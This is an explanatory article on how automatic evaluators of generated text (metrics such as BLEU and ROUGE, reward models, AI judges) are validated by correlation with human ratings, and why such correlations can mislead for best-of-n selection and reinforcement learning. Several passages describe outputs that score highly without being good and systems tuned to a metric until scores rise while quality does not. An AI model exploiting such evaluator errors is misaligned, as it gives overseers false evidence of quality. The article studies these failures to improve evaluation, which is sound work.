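# Correlation with Human Ratings as a Test of Metrics, Reward Models and AI Judges

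## How automatic evaluators are used and how they are checked against people

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores another program's output, usually text. Developers of translation systems, summarizers and chatbots use evaluators because their systems generate far more text than they can pay people to read. Developers normally test an evaluator before relying on it. They ask people to rate a fixed set of outputs, then compute how closely the evaluator's scores follow the ratings. If the agreement is high, they declare the evaluator valid. Researchers call this test a *meta-evaluation*.

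Developers have used correlation with human judgments to validate automatic evaluators for more than twenty years. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates how the developers of well-known evaluators first validated them. Most reported such a correlation, from BLEU, a translation metric of 2002, to Prometheus, a language model tuned in 2023 to grade long answers. Many evaluators are now also used to choose which of several outputs a user sees, or to provide the signal that trains a language model. These uses lead to more of whatever the evaluator scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. It is much less clear that a good correlation on a fixed set of outputs shows that an evaluator is reliable for these uses.

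### Three kinds of evaluator

The oldest kind is the *text metric*, a formula or fairly small neural network that usually measures how similar an output is to a *reference*, a version written by a person for comparison. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which a system translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A correct translation is "We don't speak Italian." The metric BLEU counts the words and word sequences that the output shares with the reference. Ignoring punctuation, two of the output's four words and one of its three two-word sequences match, although the translation gets both the speakers and the language wrong. In the paper's example, it scores 25 out of 100. Later text metrics such as COMET instead use a neural network trained on human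 ratings from earlier years.

A *reward model* is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the model so that its scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two answers predict those choices, by a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

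P(people prefer answer 1) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

One test prompt in *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) is "Name a color of the rainbow". If a reward model gives "green" a score of 3 and "brown" a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer "green" about 88 percent of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is meaningful.

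An *AI judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted or tuned to grade outputs. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built one for translation from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They prompted the model to give each passage a quality score, without requiring it to identify errors or justify the score. They did no training. Instead, they wrote a range of prompts, compared the resulting scores with human annotations from earlier years, and kept a combination of prompt and model that separated error-free translations well from faulty ones at low cost. They therefore used agreement with people both to choose this judge and as evidence for it.

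The kinds of automatic evaluator overlap. For example, MetricX-25, an entry in a contest for translation metrics, is a fine-tuned version of Google's language model Gemma 3.

### Three uses

An automatic evaluator's errors do the least harm when it is used to compare systems. Researchers run each system on the same inputs, average the evaluator's scores and rank the systems. The organizers of the 2025 translation contest at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, used automatic metrics to choose which systems' outputs human raters would evaluate. According to Lavie and colleagues, some systems that had translated into the wrong language, dialect or script got through because the automatic filter had not flagged them. Such errors can put a system in the wrong place in a ranking, but they don't change its translations.

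Developers also use evaluators to select among outputs. A language model draws its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In *best-of-n*, a developer samples n answers to one prompt, scores each with the evaluator and keeps the one with the highest score. The evaluator has no influence when n = 1, but when n = 1,000 the user sees only the highest-scoring of a thousand answers. The number n therefore sets the *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly the procedure favors outputs that score well.

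The third use is training. The model being trained, called the *policy*, answers a batch of prompts, and the evaluator scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The cycle repeats with new batches, often for thousands of steps, so from the second batch onward the evaluator is scoring answers from a model that its own earlier scores have altered.

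Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from the original with the *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence). For each of many outputs of the new policy, they subtract the logarithm of its probability under the original policy from the logarithm of its probability under the new one, then average the differences. The result is zero if the policy has not changed. If the original model gave each of two replies half of the time and the trained model always gives the same one, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7. If the trained model instead always gives a reply that the original gave once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is about 6.9. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of outputs, although it does not change the model's parameters. The divergence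 measures the size of the shift but not whether the answers became better or worse.

Researchers used text metrics as training signals before reward models became common. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how researchers trained translation, captioning and summarization systems on metrics that counted overlapping words, and got disfluent text with high scores. Metrics that compared meanings reduced the problem, and it became standard to validate a new metric first and then try it as a reward. For example, BLEURT's developers introduced it in 2020, and that year's WMT metrics contest tested it against human ratings. By 2021, other researchers were assessing it as a training reward.

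### Measuring agreement

Suppose a system has produced five translations of one sentence, and both people and an evaluator have scored them from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

| Output | Human rating | Evaluator score | Human rank | Evaluator rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 70 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 20 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely a plot of one score against the other follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. To calculate it, one subtracts from each score the mean of its column (60 for the ratings, 70 for the evaluator), multiplies the two deviations for each output and adds up the products (300 + 400 − 100 + 0 + 800 = 1,400). One then divides this sum by the square root of 3,400 × 1,000, where the two factors are the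 columns' summed squared deviations, and gets 0.76.

*Spearman correlation* is Pearson correlation applied to the ranks, so only the order of the outputs counts. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an output's two ranks and *n* is the number of outputs. If four of five outputs are off by one rank and the fifth matches, Σ*d*² is 4 and the coefficient is 0.80.

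*Kendall correlation* is based on whether the evaluator and the human raters put each pair of outputs in the same order. Five outputs form ten pairs. The evaluator orders eight of them as the human raters do and reverses two, A with B and C with D. Kendall's coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, which here is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in the right order, here 0.80. Without ties, Kendall's coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so either can be calculated from the other. Ordering the pairs by coin toss would give a Kendall's coefficient of about 0 and an accuracy of about 0.5.

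The same set of scores has therefore produced correlations of 0.76, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80, so a claim that an evaluator "correlates at 0.8 with people" is incomplete unless it names the coefficient. The gap can be much wider on real data. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) studied 60 translations from the ancient physician Galen and found that the metric BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings but a Spearman correlation of only 0.43.

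The correlation also depends on which outputs enter the same calculation. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports Kendall's coefficient in two versions. One ranks the competing translations of each sample and averages over the samples, and the other pools all translations of all samples. Researchers can also average each system's scores and correlate the averages, which they call a *system-level* result. A *segment-level* result correlates the scores of individual passages.

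The coefficients work equally well for comparing evaluators with one another. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) includes an appendix of Pearson correlations between the metrics used in its ranking, computed over about 14,000 paragraph scores per language pair. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, correlated with a GPT-4.1 judge at 0.48 on translations from Czech into German but at 0.09 from English into Bhojpuri, so at least one of the two must have been unreliable for Bhojpuri.

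### The standard check in each field

In translation, the standard check is WMT's yearly contest for evaluators. The 2025 edition, described by Lavie and colleagues, covered 16 language pairs and 48 evaluators, with about 20 translation systems per pair. For most pairs, human raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). At the system level, the organizers used a softened form of pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they calculated the statistical confidence that one was better, first from the evaluator's scores and then from the human ratings, and gave the evaluator more credit the closer the two values were. At the segment level, they counted how often an evaluator ranked two translations of the same source text in the same order as the raters did, with a special rule for ties. They tested text metrics, fine-tuned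 evaluators and twelve off-the-shelf language models used as judges in this way.

The rules have changed little since then. WMT (2026) announced that it would base the official results of its latest contest on correlation with human judgments, with BLEU and GPT-5.6 Terra among the baselines. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* uses Kendall's coefficient and the softened pairwise accuracy to test evaluators of translated speech. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, presents small open models as a viable alternative to large proprietary judges, also on the evidence of system-level correlation with human judgments.

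Reward models lacked a common test for longer. Gehrmann points out that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contains no evaluation of its reward model. Lambert and colleagues created a common test called RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a "chosen" answer that is verifiably better and a "rejected" one that is worse. For example, the chosen answer may be correct code and the rejected answer the same code with a bug. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the chosen answer higher, and its accuracy is the share of prompts it gets right. This is pairwise accuracy with one pair per prompt, and guessing yields 50 percent.

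Malik and colleagues made the test harder in RewardBench 2. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25 percent. The labels come only partly from people. For an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", a small program checks whether an answer complies, and for factual questions two language models must agree on the label. AI judges appear on the same leaderboard as reward models.

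Researchers usually measure how often an AI judge agrees with human raters and compare that with how often the raters agree with each other. Gehrmann gave several language models the instructions that human annotators had received for SEAHORSE, a large collection of rated summaries, and asked whether the source article supported each summary. On 7,793 examples, the models matched the human label 70 to 74 percent of the time. Human raters agree with each other 73 percent of the time, so by this measure the models do about as well as another person would. Two other results suggest that this comparison overstates how well the models do. An older evaluator that other researchers had trained for this task reached a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, while no general-purpose model exceeded 0.50. Two of the strongest models also agreed with each other on 89 percent of the examples,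 more often than people do. Gehrmann infers that they rely on similar features of the text. If so, they probably share some mistakes, and a second judge would be a weak check on the first.

Gehrmann argues that research on metrics and research on reward models should inform each other, because both kinds of evaluator take in generated text and return a score that should match human preference. Metrics tend to be specialized, whereas reward models have to judge many kinds of task, and he holds that neither can replace the other. In his sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10 percent of citations went from one field to the other. He illustrates the problems this separation causes with a multilingual version of RewardBench. Its makers had concluded from the models' results on hard translation questions that such cases call for more sophisticated mechanisms, but they had not tried any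 translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on the same questions. From English into Chinese it picked the better translation 86 percent of the time, against 80 percent for the much larger GPT-4o, but from German into English it managed only 59 percent against 71. He could use the metric on a reward model benchmark without modification because both fields test whether an evaluator orders a fixed set of outputs as the labels do. Objections to this kind of test therefore apply to metrics, reward models and AI judges alike.

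### The case against the practice

The objection can take the form of a short argument.

1. A validation must concern the use to which developers put the evaluator.
2. Selection and training change which outputs the evaluator scores.
3. Agreement with people on the old outputs does not bound the evaluator's errors on the new ones.

Therefore, correlation on unoptimized outputs does not validate an evaluator as a target for selection or training.

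Few researchers would deny premise 1, and the WMT results support it even without any optimization. In 2025, GPT-4.1 came first at ranking whole systems, scoring 0.849 out of a possible 1. But it shared eighteenth place at ordering translations of the same text, far behind chrF, a simple metric that counts matching character sequences. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 is a good choice for ranking systems, but there is little reason to use it to pick the best of several translations.

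Premise 2 nearly describes selection and training. A comparison of systems uses the evaluator's scores for all five outputs in the table above. Best-of-n returns output B to the user and discards the rest, so only the highest score matters, and training produces outputs that were never in the table. The effect already appears in ordinary test sets, because some translation systems in the WMT contest had been tuned on popular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that had probably been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Dropping systems also alters a test set in other ways (one small AI judge's agreement fell by 0.09), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Lavie and colleagues nonetheless warn developers against judging a system by any metric used in its training.

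Premise 3 is the disputed one, and both sides could be right about the table. The evaluator is imperfect, but best-of-5 with it works well. It returns B, which people rated 80, while a random pick would average 60. Suppose there were a sixth output, F, a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source, and people rated it 10 while the evaluator rated it 95. Best-of-6 would return F. The coefficients for A to E would stay the same, and this failure could not have been predicted from them.

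Premise 3 is hard to dispute on logical grounds, since scores on five outputs place no limit on the score of a sixth. But developers usually want a forecast rather than a guarantee, and agreement on ordinary outputs might be a good one if outputs like F are rare, or if the evaluators that agree best with people also make the fewest errors of that kind. Malik and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlates strongly with the results of best-of-n selection. Gehrmann, however, cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He expects evaluators to track human preferences over most of the distribution but diverge from them in the tail, on inputs that seldom occur. How often selection and training reach that tail, and how wrong the scores are there, are empirical questions.

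## What a correlation with human ratings measures

A correlation coefficient depends on the outputs and ratings used to calculate it as well as on the evaluator. If researchers change the systems, the texts or the raters, the coefficient can change a great deal, even if the evaluator stays the same and nobody optimizes outputs for its scores. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human ratings of translations between English and German varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that it was low for most of 2006 to 2012 because the systems compared included strong rule-based ones, which tend to get low BLEU scores. The subject of the texts matters too. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, cite a comparison in which two families of summarization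 metrics reached Spearman correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human ratings on news, but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text.

### Systems and single outputs

Suppose three systems each translate four passages. Each cell below gives the human rating first and the evaluator's score second. The numbers are invented.

| System | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
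| P | 70 / 70 | 30 / 70 | 70 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| Q | 80 / 40 | 80 / 80 | 40 / 80 | 40 / 40 | 60 / 60 |
| R | 50 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 70 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level Pearson correlation is 1. Across the twelve individual translations, it is 0.14. The evaluator's score differs from the human rating by 40 points on half of them, but each system has one score that is too high and one that is too low, so the errors cancel in the averages. A researcher who wants to know which system is best can rely on this evaluator. A developer who uses it to pick the best translation of each passage gets an average human rating of 57.5, slightly below the 60 expected from picking at random.

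Real evaluators show the same pattern. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to judge the answers of several question-answering systems and compared the judgments with ROUGE, a metric that, like BLEU, counts the overlap with a reference. ROUGE correlated well with the judgments across systems, but the correlation across the answers of a single system was 0.31.

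### Outlier systems

A system-level correlation is usually computed from ten to twenty points, and one unusual point can determine it. Mathur and colleagues studied the 2019 WMT contest, in which two of the 22 English–German systems were far worse than the rest. Without those two, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Its original correlation came almost entirely from correctly giving the worst system a low score.

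To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured each system's distance from the median human score and divided it by a typical distance. They calculated the typical distance from medians too, because an outlier distorts means and standard deviations. They removed systems whose result exceeded 2.5. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation. Most metrics scored one poor Gujarati–English system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Because this removal hid a real error, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

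### Systems of similar quality

The organizers of the 2019 contest ranked the systems by human rating and recalculated the correlation for only the best N, gradually lowering N to four. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation shrank as N fell and approached zero or turned negative. The metrics seemed able to tell bad systems from good ones, but not to rank the best ones.

Mathur and colleagues doubt that the data show this. They moved a window of four systems along the ranking, from worst to best, and found that the correlation was unstable throughout. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. With larger windows, the correlation was steadier and showed no consistent trend with system quality. Four systems of similar quality are too few to give a meaningful coefficient, whether the systems are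 good or bad.

Part of the drop follows from arithmetic. Statisticians call it *range restriction*: when the objects being compared differ less in quality, the correlation falls even if the evaluator's errors stay the same size. Suppose the evaluator's score for a system is its true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. If σ_q is the standard deviation of quality across systems and σ_e that of the error, then

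*r* = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

Suppose the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. In a mixed field where quality varies with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 10 / √125, or 0.89. Among the leading systems, where quality might vary with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 2 / √29, or 0.37. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but it is much less useful to a researcher choosing between leading systems. If the errors follow a bell curve, the evaluator picks the better of two systems 92 percent of the time when they are 10 points apart and 56 percent of the time when they are 1 point apart.

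Most comparisons in research are of the harder kind. Translation papers typically report gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, and in the 2019 data Mathur and colleagues found that human raters confirmed a difference of that size only about half the time. Checking a second metric gives limited protection, because they also found that over half of each metric's mistaken comparisons were shared by all four other metrics.

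In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that most of ROUGE's apparent agreement with human ratings of summaries came from pairs of systems that were easy to order. They used two collections of rated news summaries, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25, each with 100 rated summaries per system. The recent papers they surveyed claimed an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE points on this kind of text, so they calculated Kendall's coefficient over all pairs of systems and again over only the pairs whose ROUGE scores differed by at most 0.5. The coefficient fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0.0 on REALSumm. BERTScore, which compares meanings, did better but also fell on SummEval, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth of pairs.

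These estimates are rough. SummEval has only about 24 close pairs, so a coefficient of 0.08 means roughly 13 are in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. Even over all pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for one version of ROUGE ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch, Dror and Roth halved the average width of such intervals on SummEval by averaging the metric's scores over all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 with human ratings. They doubt that the existing human ratings, which are still noisy, are enough to separate systems of similar quality.

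### Noise in the human ratings

Raters disagree, and their disagreement sets a ceiling on the correlation that any evaluator can reach. Suppose an evaluator always returned the exact average that an unlimited number of raters would give. Each single rating still differs from that average. If γ is the variance among raters of the same output divided by the variance in quality between outputs, the perfect evaluator's Pearson correlation with single ratings is

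*r*_max = 1 / √(1 + γ)

When Chaganty and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of news summaries from 1 to 3, γ was 1.00, which implies a ceiling of 0.71. An evaluator that reached 0.60 on these ratings would be only 0.11 below the ceiling. With three raters per summary, γ would fall to 0.33 and the ceiling would rise to 0.87. The ceiling also depends on what the raters are asked to do. When the crowdworkers instead edited each summary until it was good, and the researchers measured how much they had changed, γ was 0.36 and the ceiling was 0.86.

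Averaging over many outputs removes much of this noise at the system level, but not all of it. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) repeatedly resampled the human ratings for 1,324 pairs of translation systems from four years of WMT to see how often the human verdict on a pair would change. They estimate that an evaluator that knew the true order of every pair would still disagree with the human verdicts on about 5 percent of them. BERTScore disagreed on 10 percent and BLEU on 14 percent. In these data, most of the disagreement came from the metrics' own errors rather than from noise in the ratings.

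When a metric and a small human study disagree about two systems of similar quality, the metric may be right, because a small study can't reliably detect a small difference. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from an annotator who makes no random errors, because some passages are harder to translate than others. The five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 scored within 3 points of each other. An automatic metric can score any number of outputs and always gives the same output the same score. Averaged over all pairs of systems, BERTScore ordered them about as accurately as 600 human judgments per system did. This argument for the metric assumes that human raters are correct on average.

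### Raising the score without raising quality

A correlation coefficient also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, although developers can exploit some much more easily than others. Chaganty and colleagues sorted 1,455 answers by whether people had judged them correct and whether ROUGE had scored them above 0.5.

| | ROUGE above 0.5 | ROUGE below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 19.6% | 56.0% |
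| Wrong answer | 1.3% | 23.1% |

More than half of the answers were correct but worded differently from the reference. One system defined onomatopoeia correctly but got a ROUGE score of 0.23. A developer could raise the average ROUGE score by rewording such answers, without correcting any wrong ones. A developer who corrected wrong answers but worded them differently from the reference might see little change in ROUGE. High scores for wrong answers were rare, and some came from faulty references. Two systems answered "37 to 41 weeks" to a question about when a fetus can be felt moving, which is wrong but scored 1.0 because it matched the reference.

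On these answers, a high ROUGE score was a good sign, since 94 percent of those scoring above 0.5 were correct. But the systems' developers had not deliberately produced answers that fell in the upper right or lower left cell. Developers of summarization systems in the mid-2000s had more reason to optimize for ROUGE, because the yearly Document Understanding Conference (DUC) used it to score their entries. According to Chaganty and colleagues, these developers did so until their systems' scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, while human ratings of the systems hardly improved.

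The original analysis, *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008), covers the contests of 2005 to 2007. It found that ROUGE correlated very strongly with responsiveness, a human rating of how well a summary meets the request behind it, both among summaries written by people and among those written by systems. Yet people rated the human summaries much higher, and ROUGE did not account for the gap. The two findings are compatible because a correlation does not change when every score in a group rises by the same amount. If ROUGE ranks the summaries correctly within each group but gives both groups the same average, the correlation within each group can be perfect even though the metric misses the largest difference in the data.

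Nobody entered the same systems in DUC with and without tuning, so it was not a controlled experiment. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) also describes the result more cautiously, as a mismatch between ROUGE and human ratings for some of the systems. Still, it is an early case in which a metric with an excellent correlation stopped reflecting the most important difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Conroy and Dang responded by combining several versions of ROUGE into one score, weighted to maximize its correlation with human ratings of responsiveness. Translation contests now allow for the risk. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, from WMT's 2025 contest, warns that its automatic scores might favor systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and leaves the final ranking to human ratings.

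### Repairs to the coefficient

Researchers have answered most of the statistical objections by changing the formula. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces these changes at WMT. Until 2013 the contest used Spearman correlation, which penalizes a metric equally for swapping two nearly equal systems and two very different ones. From 2014 it used Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of differences but is sensitive to outliers. In 2021 the organizers changed to pairwise accuracy over systems. With 22 systems there are 231 pairs, and one extreme system appears in only 21 of them, so it can no longer dominate the result. But pairwise accuracy, like Spearman correlation, ignores the size of differences. It is also too coarse to separate many metrics. On the 2022 English–German data, Thompson and colleagues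 found that 21 metrics received only 11 different values, and five of them tied.

*Soft pairwise accuracy*, the softened form that the 2025 contest used, has been the official system-level measure since 2024. It expresses confidence as a p-value. For two systems, a program randomly swaps their scores on individual passages, recalculates the difference between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The share of shuffles that produce at least the observed difference is the p-value. A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 that it is worse, and 0.5 that nothing separates them. The metric's result is the average, over all pairs of systems, of

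1 − |*p*_human − *p*_metric|

If the p-value is 0.02 from the ratings and 0.40 from the metric, both favor the first system, so pairwise accuracy gives full credit. Soft pairwise accuracy gives 0.62, because the metric's preference is much less certain. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the ratings and the metric favor different systems, so pairwise accuracy gives no credit. Soft pairwise accuracy gives 0.90, because both rate the systems as almost equal. P-values lie between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of an outlier. On the 2022 English–German data, soft pairwise accuracy gave all 21 metrics different values and raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of a possible 210.

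Ties are a further problem when single outputs are compared. Expert raters in the 2022 contest counted errors and weighted them by severity, so two flawless translations got the same score. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, report that 53 percent of the pairs of English–German translations of the same source were tied. Metrics that return decimals almost never produce ties, while AI judges that return round numbers produce many. The versions of Kendall's coefficient that WMT had used gave no credit for a correct tie. Suppose the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one pair out of 15 wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that the raters tied. Three of these versions give the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0.

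Metric developers could have exploited how ties were handled. If an evaluator gives every translation of a passage the same score, Kendall's coefficient is undefined for that passage, and the organizers left it out of the average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag rounded a leading metric's scores into a few coarse levels. This made its scores equal on the hard passages, where they had been close together, so those passages were left out and the metric's correlation rose sharply.

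To fix this, they count a pair as correct if the metric orders it as the raters did or if both call it a tie. They then choose the threshold below which a difference in the metric's scores counts as a tie, by trying the possible values and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy. This step, which they call *tie calibration*, allows a fair comparison between metrics with and without ties. It also closes the loophole, because every passage now counts. On the English–German data the best metric reached an accuracy of 0.605, but a dummy metric that called every pair a tie reached 0.534. The thresholds also depend on the data. For Chinese–English, where 23 percent of pairs were tied in one year and 41 percent in the next, the best threshold for one year did not work well for the other. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, have since proposed another measure for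 single passages, which correlates the differences between systems' scores on the same passage.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, assume that people will go on rating some outputs and ask how many ratings a metric makes unnecessary. Suppose a metric puts one system 6 points ahead of another on 10,000 passages. People rate 200 further passages and put that system 2 points ahead, while the metric puts it 5 points ahead on the same 200. The metric exaggerated the lead by 3 points, so subtracting 3 from 6 gives a corrected estimate of 3 points for the large set. This estimate is right on average even if the metric is biased, and it varies less from sample to sample than one based on the 200 ratings alone. Chaganty and colleagues used the same principle in 2018 and cut the cost of human evaluation by 7 to 13 percent.

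The number of human ratings a metric saves depends on how closely its score differences between two systems track the human ones, passage by passage. When the unrated set is much larger than the rated one, the share of ratings saved is approximately the square of the Pearson correlation between the metric and human differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings. Gao and colleagues average this square over all pairs of systems and call it the *prediction-powered saving ratio*. On six WMT datasets, the ratio separated metrics more sharply than the other system-level measures and ranked them more consistently with fewer passages. The underlying method also protects against false confidence. When Gao and colleagues relied only on GEMBA, an AI judge, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true human difference about 30 percent of the time, compared with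 close to 95 percent with the method's correction.

As Gao and colleagues note, the ratio does not measure agreement, because squaring removes the sign. A metric that correlates with human ratings at −0.5 saves as many ratings as one that correlates at 0.5, since the correction reverses its scores. In best-of-n, the negatively correlated metric would tend to select the worst answer. The ratio is therefore suitable for assessing an evaluator that works alongside human raters, but using it to choose one that replaces them would be dangerous.

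All of these measures are computed on outputs that already exist. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) still describes the meta-evaluation of translation metrics as agreement with human annotations over a fixed pool of systems. The pool does not contain output F, the sixth translation in the earlier example, so none of the repairs would detect an error like the one on that output.

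## Telling apart answers to the same prompt

Best-of-n picks the answer that the evaluator scores highest among several answers to the same prompt. Yet many published correlations pool the answers to all prompts. An evaluator's scores can correlate well with human ratings on pooled data just because it gives higher scores on easy prompts, where most answers are good, than on hard ones, where most are bad.

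Training also depends only on differences within a prompt. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy along the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which the reward rises fastest. For one prompt *x*, the gradient is

∇E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] = E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*)) ∇log π(*y* | *x*)]

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y*, and *r̄*(*x*) is the average reward of its answers to *x*. What counts is how far an answer scores above or below the prompt's average. If the evaluator gave every answer to *x* another 20 points, the average would also rise by 20 and the gradient would stay the same.

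### Prompt averages and deviations

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two sources of agreement. Let *S* be the evaluator's score for an answer and *O* its reference label, the value that the researcher treats as correct. Each is the sum of the average for the prompt, *m*, and the answer's deviation from that average, *d*:

*S* = *m*_S + *d*_S

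*O* = *m*_O + *d*_O

The *within-prompt correlation* is the correlation between *d*_S and *d*_O. The pooled correlation mixes it with agreement about the prompts:

*r*_pooled = (Cov(*m*_S, *m*_O) + Cov(*d*_S, *d*_O)) / √(Var(*S*) Var(*O*))

Only the second covariance helps anyone choose between answers to the same prompt.

In Landesberg's main test, the pooled correlation between an AI judge and the labels was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. From these figures one can calculate that agreement about differences between prompts contributed about 0.41 to the pooled correlation, and agreement about differences between answers to the same prompt only 0.06. The pooled correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge had been unable to tell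 answers to the same prompt apart, and 0.63 if it had told them apart perfectly. It therefore hardly reflects this ability, which a judge needs in order to choose among answers to a prompt.

RewardBench and WMT's segment-level test avoid this problem because they compare only outputs for the same prompt or passage. But they count correctly ordered pairs, and two metrics or reward models with the same count can still differ in the quality of the answer they rank first.

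### The value of a selection

Landesberg measures the result of selection in two ways. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the selected answer is the one with the highest label. *Recovery* is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the evaluator achieves:

recovery = (selected − random) / (best − random)

Here "selected" is the average label of the answers the evaluator selects, "random" is the average label of answers picked at random, and "best" is the average label of the best answers available. Recovery is 100 percent if the evaluator always selects the best answer, zero if it does as well as random picking, and negative if it does worse.

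In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers to a prompt have values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so perfect selection would gain 0.1575. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer has to pick at random, so recovery is zero and top-1 accuracy is 25 percent. The tied score may still be about right for the prompt as a whole, in which case it helps the pooled correlation.

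If the judge in the example ties the answers worth 0.90 and 0.70 for first place, a random choice between them is worth 0.80 on average, and recovery is 37 percent. If it instead ranks the 0.70 answer first, the 0.90 answer second and the other two in the right order, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, but recovery is −27 percent because the user gets the answer worth 0.70.

Landesberg's main test uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt has four answers. Two come from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Choosing the answer it scored highest gave a top-1 accuracy of 31.6 percent and recovered 21.0 percent of the possible improvement, with a 95 percent confidence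 interval of 18.9 to 23.3.

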